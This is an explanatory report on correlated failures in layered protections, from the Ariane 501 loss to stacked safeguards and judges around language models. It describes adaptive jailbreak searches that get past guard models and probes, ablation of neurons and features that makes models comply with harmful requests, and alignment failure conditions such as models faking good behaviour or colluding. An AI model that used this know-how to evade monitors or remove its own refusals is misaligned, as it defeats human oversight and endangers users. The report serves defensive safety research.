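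Both units had tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. Linköping University's *Fel som leder till fel*, a course page that reproduces the board's chain of events, gives the format as a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, where this conversion had caused no such failure, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The loss therefore required both the old software and the new trajectory.

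The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. That makes sense after a random hardware fault, when the other unit is probably still working, but not after a design fault that both units share. The board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures and noted that the shutdowns had disabled "two still healthy critical units". In the beta-factor model, beta was 1 for this cause, so the backup provided no protection.

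The engineers never tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, and in simulations of the whole flight they replaced the units with software that imitated them. The board concluded that including the real units in those simulations could have revealed the failure.

### How engineers look for shared causes

Engineers often start with a checklist of what components have in common, such as design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment. They group components that share several of these and treat the members of each group as able to fail together. The choice of groups is partly a judgement, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can make the risk look too high as well as too low.

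Engineers need records from many plants to estimate how often a group fails together, because a single plant may go years without a joint failure. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search failure reports from US nuclear power plants for common-cause events and enter them in a database, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such records also help engineers find causes missing from their checklists.

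Once engineers know what components share, they can try to separate the components. Putting two pumps in different rooms protects against a fire, and servicing them on different days makes one mistake less likely to disable both. But separation can't remove a design fault. Two AI classifiers trained from the same base model on the same examples share a design, even if they run in different data centres.

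Diversity is the usual defence against design faults. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps on separate microprocessors, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. But diversity costs more, and two different designs can still share a mistaken specification.

Verifying that diversity has worked is also difficult. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in ten billion runs. Checking that figure would take tens of billions of runs.

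### Accidents in which no component fails

The psychologist James Reason popularised what became known as the Swiss cheese model of layered protection. Each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If the holes are in unrelated places, adding slices makes an accident much less likely. Eckhardt and Lee's result explains why the holes tend to be in the same places. The model is less useful when one protection affects another, because it treats them as separate.

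Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding connections. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. Perrow's argument is therefore more useful as a reason to expect surprises than for predicting how often they will happen.

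Nancy Leveson went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and that the software had registered it as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs, sensors and software all worked within their specifications. Ariane 501 partly fits this description, because the units shut down as programmed.

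Spera's two office agents are a similar case: they leak the records even though each does its own job correctly. A fault tree made only of component failures could not represent this. Vesely and colleagues recognised the general problem in 1981, writing that a system "is not simply equal to the sum of its parts".

Leveson instead starts from the commands that parts of a system give each other and asks when each command would be dangerous. For example, "Shut off the engines" is safe on the ground but disastrous 40 metres above it. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) takes a related approach to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Sakharov argues that safety also depends on the combination of states and on how operators move from one state to another, so keeping each measurement within its own limit isn't enough.

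Such methods still depend on what the analysts can imagine. During a test at the collider in 2008, an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was far greater than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

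## Do the safeguards around a language model fail independently?

Safeguards around a language model often fail together. Two model judges that check the same actions miss many of the same ones, so the second adds much less protection than their separate miss rates suggest. A judge and a list of fixed rules have failed almost independently, but only in a test with no attacker. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that work with data, calls it an open question whether the layers of safeguards around such agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

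### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

Suppose safeguards A and B check the same harmful inputs, and that A misses a share *a* of them and B misses a share *b*. The share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = *a* × *b* + φ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

The product *a* × *b* is the prediction if A and B miss inputs independently. φ (phi) is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, whether A misses an input and whether B misses it. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if A and B tend to miss the same inputs, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds whatever causes the overlap.

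If safeguards A and B each miss 10% of inputs, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of inputs. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%. For the same φ, the relative error from assuming independence grows as the safeguards improve. If each misses only 1% of inputs, the joint miss rate is 0.41%, about 41 times the 0.01% expected under independence.

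φ can be low even when two safeguards are far from independent. If safeguard A misses half of all inputs and safeguard B misses 5%, φ cannot exceed 0.23, even when A misses every input that B misses. A tester should therefore compare φ with the highest value that the two miss rates allow.

### Three different measurements

The formula applies only when both safeguards see the same inputs. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, point out that testers can mean three things by saying that safeguards fail together. Telling these meanings apart requires distinguishing a harmful request (what the attacker wants) from a prompt (the wording the attacker uses to get it).

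| Question | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Can an attacker obtain the same requests past each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately |
| Do the safeguards miss the same prompts? | Give every safeguard the same prompts |
| What gets through the whole stack? | Attack the assembled stack |

Two safeguards, A and B, can both be vulnerable on the same request without missing any of the same prompts. For example, an attacker may find one prompt for the request that only B blocks and another that only A blocks. An attacker who works against the pair might still find a third prompt that gets past both, so the pair isn't necessarily safe just because no earlier prompt did so.

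Combining safeguards can also change how each one behaves. If one safeguard rewrites the prompt or adds instructions, the model produces different text and activations, so the other safeguards check material that wasn't present when they were tested alone.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and colleagues measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. Two of the safeguards check for statistically unusual text. Two are probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. One is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. The remaining two are a priming prompt that encourages refusal and an aggregator that runs several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority response.

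The main attack was an automated evolutionary search that adapted its prompts to each safeguard. Alotaibi and colleagues ran it three times on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna with no safeguards.

The search is partly random, so it doesn't break exactly the same requests every time. When Alotaibi and colleagues compared independent runs on the undefended Vicuna, φ averaged 0.620. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to fail together, with a φ of about 0.62, because some requests are easy to break and the search keeps breaking them.

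Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest value was only 0.026 above the baseline from two runs of the attack with no safeguards, and the three estimates of that baseline differed by up to 0.094, so no pair was clearly above it. The safeguards don't fail independently, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pair shares a flaw of its own.

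An earlier version of the study reported a φ of 0.30 to 0.75 for every measurable pair and had no such baseline. In the revision, Alotaibi and colleagues explain that an earlier version also reused the same random numbers for different safeguards. When two safeguards didn't affect the search, it therefore ran almost identically for both, which made their failures look more alike.

The test on shared prompts shows how misleading φ can be without an undefended model for comparison. Alotaibi and colleagues gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts from their searches. One of the text filters and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so the same harmful answers got past both, and their φ was 1.000. Each also had a φ of 1.000 with the model that had no safeguards. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that the two safeguards have an identical blind spot.

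### A safeguard that depends on the attack

The guard model seemed to be the exception, since it cut the evolutionary search's success rate on Vicuna from 0.74 to 0.03. Alotaibi and colleagues then tried a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its prompts based on the target's replies. This attack used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search.

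| Safeguard | Evolutionary search | Language-model attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The language-model attacker was much weaker than the evolutionary search against the undefended model but about six times as successful against the guard. About 81% of its attempts against the guard failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, and a difference of 3 points on 300 attempts could easily be luck. The 81% is therefore weak evidence for Alotaibi and colleagues' claim that the guard is still not useless. The priming prompt, which didn't help against the evolutionary search, did best against the language-model attacker.

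The attacker adapted to each safeguard separately, so the table doesn't show how the guard would handle prompts written for the undefended model. Based on these results, an auditor who tried only the evolutionary search would keep the guard and probably discard the priming prompt. Any estimate of how well two safeguards complement each other therefore needs to name the attack and the model.

### What the assembled stack let through

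The evolutionary search succeeded on 2.3% of attempts against all seven safeguards and 3.0% against the guard model alone. These rates are too low to show whether the other six safeguards added anything, so Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the stack without the guard model.

The stack of six safeguards let through 57.3% of requests. The predicted share was 47.3%, which is the share that the search got past every one of the six when it attacked them separately. Four stacks of two safeguards also let through 7 to 9 percentage points more than predicted. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute these gaps to interactions between safeguards.

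Luck in the search could explain much of the difference. If two runs on undefended Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests with a φ of 0.62, then by the formula above both succeed on only 67%. Combining separate runs would therefore underestimate the success rate by 7 points even for a stack with no safeguards. The gap should be larger for six runs, since a request counts only if all six succeed. Alotaibi and colleagues could check this by combining several runs on the undefended model in the same way.

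Comparing each stack with its strongest member avoids this problem, because both rates come from a single search per request. The best of the six safeguards let through 64.7% alone, and stacking all six reduced that rate by about 7 percentage points. None of the four pairs outperformed its stronger member. On Llama-2, the stack of six let through slightly more than the best single safeguard did (6.3% compared with 5.3%).

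False refusals provide clearer evidence of an interaction, because the test used fixed harmless prompts and needed no search. When Alotaibi and colleagues tested the safeguards separately, 60 of the 100 prompts were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, so each of those 23 refusals needed at least two safeguards together. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute these extra refusals mainly to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which both change what the model generates.

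The result was even worse on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Separate tests predicted that the assembled stack would refuse 90% of them, but it refused 99.5% (398). A developer who combined the results of separate tests would have underestimated how often the finished product refuses harmless prompts.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang studied a different kind of stack, which checks an AI agent's actions before they run. The checks were a list of 174 text-matching rules and four model judges (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude). Yang gave them 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. No attacker adapted the actions to the checks.

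| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

To compare such stacks, Yang asks how many independent layers would let through the same share of dangerous actions. The calculation gives every imaginary layer the same miss rate, *g*, which is the geometric mean of the real layers' rates. For two layers, *g* is √(*a* × *b*). The number of equivalent layers is then:

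equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

The two judges in the table each miss 10.5% of dangerous actions, so *g* is 0.105. If they were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but the observed rate is 5.2%. The formula gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or about 1.3 layers, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. The same calculation gives 2.06 layers for the rules and a judge, because they missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

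The minimum number of layers is one only when the two safeguards have equal miss rates. If the rates differ, even complete overlap gives more than one layer, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two. In one collection of actions, mostly about cloud computing, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones. Complete overlap between the rules and a judge would have given 1.54 to 1.73 layers there, so the observed 1.75 to 2.05 is much weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

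Across all the data, pairs of judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 equivalent layers, and the rules paired with any one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. Yang doesn't claim to show that the rules and judges are independent. A planned test required that the odds of one layer missing an action change by less than a factor of two if the other layer missed it. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests, mostly because there were too few joint misses to measure the effect precisely.

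Neither independence nor accuracy alone guarantees that a layer is useful. Even a fully independent rule list lets through about half of what the other layer misses if it misses 53% of dangerous actions overall. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when escalations counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any stack of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught the same actions.

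### More judges or different mechanisms?

Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a DeepSeek judge, pairing it with each of the other four gave 1.26 to 1.43 equivalent layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. All nine models disagreed with the majority of people on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Majority voting among the models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%.

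Kohli estimates the number of independent votes from the average correlation between the models' errors. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ, the estimate is *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ). Nine judges with an average φ of 0.391 give 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding judges cannot raise the estimate above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges are less correlated with the others. Unlike Yang's equivalent layers, this estimate measures how much information the votes contain, not how often every judge misses.

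A second safeguard may add more protection if it works differently from the first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a probe that reads a Claude model's activations with a separate language model trained to classify conversations. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, this pair blocked more successful attacks than a pair of language-model classifiers, and the scores within the pair were less correlated. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that a probe and a language model together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model less than 10% of the time.

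Red-teamers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's production version and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system with two language-model classifiers and no probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 1.7, so the improvement could be luck.

The recorded attempts also came from people who weren't attacking this pair. In the experiments by Alotaibi and colleagues, the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts on Vicuna but none of the prompts the search had adapted to it. Their probes were probably weaker than Anthropic's, which read every layer of a much larger model. Still, a probe that complements a classifier on old attacks may not do so against someone trying to evade both.

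### Does an escalation count as a catch?

The checks in Yang's study could also escalate an action to a person for review. This protects the user only if somebody is there to review it, and Yang had no data on such reviewers. Yang therefore calculated every result twice, counting escalations first as catches and then as misses.

How escalations are counted mattered because GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to someone else for a decision, while the other judges escalated between 2 and 17. If escalations count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 8 dangerous actions and the next-best judges missed 59. If they count as misses, GPT-5.5 missed 55 and the next best missed 61, so most of its lead under the first count came from escalations.

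Yang lists five conclusions that changed when escalations counted as misses instead of catches. Counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges appeared to catch 21 more actions, but 8 of those were escalations. About half of the apparent benefit of using judges from different companies also disappeared when escalations counted as misses.

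In an older set of verdicts, the way escalations were counted determined whether the rules or a fourth judge appeared more useful. Yang compared how many additional dangerous actions each would catch when added to a stack of three judges, and summed the results over every possible stack. When escalations counted as catches, the fourth judge did slightly better, by 22 to 20. When they counted as misses, the rules did much better, by 68 to 21. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting both counts, or by measuring what reviewers do with the actions escalated to them.

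### When the model changes during the test

Yang also found that one of the judges had changed partway through the tests. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name in the call records.

The changes were spread unevenly across the collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing those collections would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to use only the batches from the more common version, but that would have left 279 dangerous actions, so Yang reported results for the full data and for each version separately.

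Different versions of a model can have very different miss rates. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run with fixed versions. Some of this difference may come from changes in how Yang presented the tasks, because Opus 4.8 missed 48 in an older run and 72 in the later one. The pattern of joint failures was more stable. In the later run, pairs of judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 equivalent layers if escalations counted as misses, and the rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.2.

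Yang draws no conclusion about why the model changed. Twelve of the 50 batches followed a refusal. Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that some higher-risk requests to Opus 5 go to a less capable model. Safety tests contain many requests that could trigger such a switch. A combination of perturbations may also trigger it more often than either change alone, in which case the tester would be comparing single changes on one model with the combination on another.

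A general model name isn't enough to detect this. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can reconstruct a test from the prompt and a general model name if the version behind that name has changed. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model produced each answer when a request falls back to another model.

### Shared flaws or hard cases?

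Alotaibi and colleagues' results don't contradict Yang's, because the two studies tested different situations. Alotaibi and colleagues tested safeguards around a single model against an attacker who adapted to them, while Yang used a fixed set of actions and judges that worked separately from the agent. Yang's result for the rules might not hold against an attacker who knows them. If the attacker always writes actions that match no rule, the stack's joint miss rate rises from 1.3% to the judge's own 10.5%.

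Neither study can establish whether safeguards fail together because they share a flaw or because some cases are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, for ordinary programs, differences in difficulty between cases are enough to produce joint failures. Both studies tried to measure difficulty and remove its effect. Alotaibi and colleagues attributed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna to difficulty with one method and 83% with another, but only 34% on Llama-2. Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang treated escalations and which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty.

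A flaw that judges share can look exactly like difficulty. Suppose every chat model has learned from similar text that a certain dangerous command is routine, so all the judges miss it. A tester who compares two judges and uses the others to measure difficulty will conclude that the command is a hard case. Adjusting the comparison for difficulty will then also remove the effect of the shared flaw.

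Alotaibi and colleagues avoided this by measuring difficulty on the model with no safeguards. But all seven safeguards protect that same model. If the model answers a certain request too readily, the answer is easy to get past every safeguard. That readiness is both a difference in difficulty between requests and a weakness shared by all seven safeguards.

Kohli instead measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 human labellers disagreed about it. The panel of nine models was 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and human disagreement explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 14% with a finer division of the items. So most of the shared errors weren't on items that people found ambiguous. This is some evidence that language models share flaws, although an item can be easy for people and hard for models for other reasons.

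The right repair for an auditor to recommend depends on why the safeguards fail together. Replacing one judge with a different mechanism should help if the cause is a flaw common to chat models, but not if the cases are hard for every known method. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest strengthening the protected model's safety training while leaving the safeguards unchanged. If the safeguards fail together because of a weakness in that model, this should reduce the correlation between their failures.

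### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

The same question applies to techniques for making the model itself safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered seven such techniques and seven conditions under which those techniques might fail. They judged each of the 49 combinations using arguments and published findings, without running experiments.

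The conditions are that developers are unwilling to pay for safety, abilities increase too far or too suddenly, models learn early to fake good behaviour, AI systems collude, narrow training causes broad misalignment, checking work is no easier than doing it, and good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. The table shows how many apply to each technique.

| Technique | What it does | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
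| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | rewards answers that people prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | rewards answers that another model prefers | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | makes models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | adjusts activations linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
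| Scientist AI | builds a system that explains but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | has people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems | 2 | 0 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and human feedback has five of them. So combining these three would protect mainly against collusion, which Dung and Mai think is not a problem for human feedback. Debate and representation engineering make a better combination. According to the table, the only condition under which both clearly fail is that good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. That condition applies to every technique except Scientist AI.

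The table may be too favourable to iterated amplification. It marks the technique as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, but according to the text, AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. If so, four conditions apply instead of two.

Techniques that share a condition tend to fail together, as programs do when the same inputs are hard for all of them. But nobody knows how likely each condition is or how often it would make each technique fail, so we can't calculate the level of risk from the number of conditions in the table. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect future evidence to change it.

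Cost differs from the other conditions because it can stop a developer from using a safeguard at all. Debate can compensate for a weakness in representation engineering only if a developer uses both, and Dung and Mai are unsure whether debate would be affordable for leading models. If it isn't, the developer has only representation engineering, which doesn't protect against a model that learned early to fake good behaviour.

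## Can protections inside a model that act only when others are disabled be found?

Researchers can find some hidden protections if they can look inside the model and already know which components those protections back up. The clearest success is on a simple language task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The evidence for backups in refusal is weaker. Some features that help a model refuse stay inactive until researchers remove others, but it is unclear how many of them are backups. Researchers also disagree about what happens when a backup seems to switch on, because the effect may come from a component that had been working against the others and stopped.

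### Self-repair

Language models process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons that processes the result. When researchers disable, or ablate, a head, the model's answer sometimes barely changes because other components make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink. Three attention heads contribute most to producing "Mary", and when they are removed, eight other heads contribute more. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found whole layers compensating for each other in a larger model and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that such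 compensation, or self-repair, is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

The simplest kind of backup works like an OR gate. Suppose a model refuses a request if unit A or unit B detects that it is harmful, and refusal scores 1 and compliance 0. Removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 1. On the additive scale, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects, or 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The entire effect is interaction, so a tester who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. In a fault tree, A and B would form a minimal cut set with two members.

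GPT-2 small only partly fits this pattern. Gong and colleagues measured how much higher the model scores the right name ("Mary") than the wrong one ("John"). The difference averages 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Three primary heads | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 1.30 |

The first two effects add up to a predicted fall of 0.58, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.72, more than half of the total. But about half of the margin remains without any of the eleven heads, so other components must help too.

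### Silent features in refusal

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* looked for something similar in refusal. The study used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of two models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into separate features. It first found a direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and gathered the features most closely aligned with it. For each request, it looked for a group of these features whose removal made the model comply. It then dropped any features whose removal barely changed how likely the model was to open with a typical refusal.

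Next, they checked whether the remaining features were active on the requests for which the search had selected them, and many were not. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 861 requests.

| | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features selected | 110 | 2,538 |
| Features found silent | 77 | 1,656 |
| Harmful answers with nothing removed | 71 | 4 |
| Harmful answers with all selected features zeroed | about 603 | about 284 |
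| Harmful answers with only the active ones zeroed | 372 | 103 |

When the researchers stopped zeroing the silent features, the number of harmful answers fell by about 38% for Llama and 64% for Gemma. Zeroing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so they concluded that removing the active features had switched on the silent ones, which then kept the model refusing.

Another possible explanation is that some features that are silent on the request may become active while the model writes its reply, even in an undamaged model. The researchers looked for activity only on the request, so they would have missed this. Their follow-up analysis suggests that it sometimes happened, because they describe keeping only the requests on which zeroing the silent features alone made a difference. Zeroing a fully dormant feature would have had no effect.

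The follow-up also recorded where in the text the silent features became active once the researchers zeroed the active ones. In Llama, 74% became active on the fixed text around the request, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. The model reads from left to right, so what it computes at that marker can't depend on whether the request is harmful. These features may still affect refusal, since the model can use what it computed at the marker when it processes later words. But the zeroing may also have disturbed the start of the text in a way that has little to do with safety. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of words, and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity.

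The researchers also turned up the silent features while asking harmless questions. Gemma began to refuse, and at one setting it called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. Llama's answers mostly became repetitive, with an occasional stray "no". This is reasonable evidence that Gemma's silent features can make it more likely to refuse, although stronger settings also made its sentences incoherent.

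Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers from Llama and five from Gemma, so the choice of features mattered. A further control, replacing the silent features with other silent ones chosen at random, would show whether those particular features were sustaining the refusal or whether almost any silent features would have the same effect.

Llama also suffered more general damage than Gemma. Its average error in predicting ordinary text rose from 2.46 to 3.35, making it about 2.4 times as uncertain about each next word. A damaged model may activate features that would never matter in normal use. Sparse autoencoders also don't give a fixed list of parts to audit, because two trained on the same data with different random starts may share only about 30% of their features.

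To find more features involved in refusal, the researchers trained a factorization machine, a statistical model that uses single features and products of pairs of features, to predict whether a request was harmful. Ablating the features it suggested overcame Llama's refusal of far more requests than ablating those chosen by a simpler model without the products, which worked on only 101. The researchers took this as evidence that refusal features interact, but they had picked the factorization machine's features for their similarity to features already known to affect refusal, and had not done this for the simpler model. The method also can't learn about a feature that is inactive throughout its training data, because every product containing that feature is zero.

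### Compact refusal circuits

Other research suggests that refusal depends on a small part of the model. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared neuron activity on harmful and harmless prompts in eight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, then silenced the 0.1% of neurons whose activity differed most. This cut refusals of 100 harmful requests by more than half in six models. The models' text remained fluent, and their scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than a point on average.

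The share of requests still refused ranged from 2% in one Qwen model to 58% in another. Backups could explain some of these refusals, but so could primary neurons that the comparison missed. Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Herring and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, and when another language model scored how harmful the answers were, the Llama models' scores rose by an average of only 6%.

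*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals by itself and whose removal made the model comply. It applied this search to three models that had not yet had safety training but already refused some harmful requests. Each set contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. Removing it almost eliminated refusals and raised the attack success rate from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

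When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on one model, they found sets that shared only 26% of their neurons on average, even though each could produce refusals by itself. They interpret this as redundancy, but two sets that can each produce refusals aren't necessarily backups for each other. If the second set were a complete and separate backup, the model would still refuse after the first was removed. It didn't, so any other set that could produce refusals must have depended on neurons in the removed set. The shared 26% may include those neurons.

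In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) worked with larger components, namely whole attention and neuron blocks. They removed only the part of a block's output that pointed in a direction linked to refusal, rather than the whole block. Doing this to 28 to 48% of the blocks they considered was 88 to 101% as effective as the usual intervention, which removes the direction from the combined output of all those blocks.

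Siu and colleagues also tried the reverse, intervening only on the blocks they had left out. The attack success rate was 1.6% for Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% for Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8% for a Mistral model and 34.6% for Qwen3 4B. They suggest that the last two models encode refusal more redundantly.

This search handles redundancy better than removing one block at a time would, because it starts with the intervention applied to every block and then restores the blocks one by one. In the OR-gate example, it would start with A and B both disabled. Restoring either one would bring refusal back, so the search would identify both as important. Searches like this can find a primary component and its backup, but they don't show which is which. Finding a compact circuit therefore doesn't rule out dormant backups, because the circuit may already contain them.

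*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a study of one class of jailbreak, found no single direction or component that cleanly controlled refusal in small Qwen models. A classifier that combined many directions could predict the refusal decision fairly well, and better than any single direction could. This fits a distributed mechanism, although it doesn't show that the parts back each other up.

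### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become more important after something else has failed. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three main heads in the Mary and John task. The method then measures each other component's effect twice, by removing it from the intact model and by removing it from a model that has already lost the primary set. The component's score is:

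score = size of effect with the primary set removed − size of effect in the intact model

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by how much the model's scores for possible next words change. They take the variance of those changes, giving more weight to words that are more likely under the intact model. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it counts as no effect.

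Suppose A is the primary set in the OR gate, and we add a unit C that does nothing. Removing either B or C from the intact model has no effect. Once A has been removed, removing B lowers refusal from 1 to 0, while removing C still has no effect, so only B gets a positive score.

Gong and colleagues use a similar example to prove that tests of individual units in an intact model can fail to identify a backup. Let *q* be 1 when the primary is working and 0 when it isn't, and let *b* be the activity of the backup. The output is:

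output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

When *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* is, so removing the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. An irrelevant unit with the same activity would give the same results, so no score calculated from them can distinguish the two. When *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, so changing the backup's activity changes the output and distinguishes it from the irrelevant unit.

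The proof shows that such a case is possible, but it doesn't show that real backups are this well hidden. It also covers only measurements of one unit at a time. A tester can also compare units in an intact model, which worked almost as well as conditional co-ablation in GPT-2 small.

A second result explains what the comparison measures. If the primary set has two members, *s* and *t*, the change in component *u*'s effect after their removal is:

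change = interaction of *u* with *s* + interaction of *u* with *t* + three-way interaction of *u*, *s* and *t*

With three primary heads there are seven such terms, and the method measures their total without estimating each one. For GPT-2 small, this takes 283 runs over the test prompts, while measuring only the pairwise terms takes 567. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total, so a change of zero doesn't prove that there are no interactions.

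The method can also miss backups that have backups of their own. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough for refusal, and the primary set contains only A. Once A is removed, removing B has no effect because C still works, and removing C has no effect because B still works, so both score zero. To discover C, the tester would have to test it with both A and B removed.

### Results on GPT-2 small and beyond

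Gong and colleagues tested whether their score could pick out the eight known backups from 141 heads. They report the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
| --- | --- |
| Removing one head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
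| Effect after removing the primary heads, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the primary heads' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result is less precise than these numbers can make it look. The top eight heads in the ranking included only four of the backups, and the top twenty about six, so an auditor would still have to check many false leads.

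The score depends heavily on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the closest matches to the real primary set in depth and in the effects of removing them. With the 16 closest matches, the score averaged 0.40, worse than guessing. Adding one unrelated head to the correct set lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out some of the correct heads did little harm, and a single primary head was enough to score 0.94.

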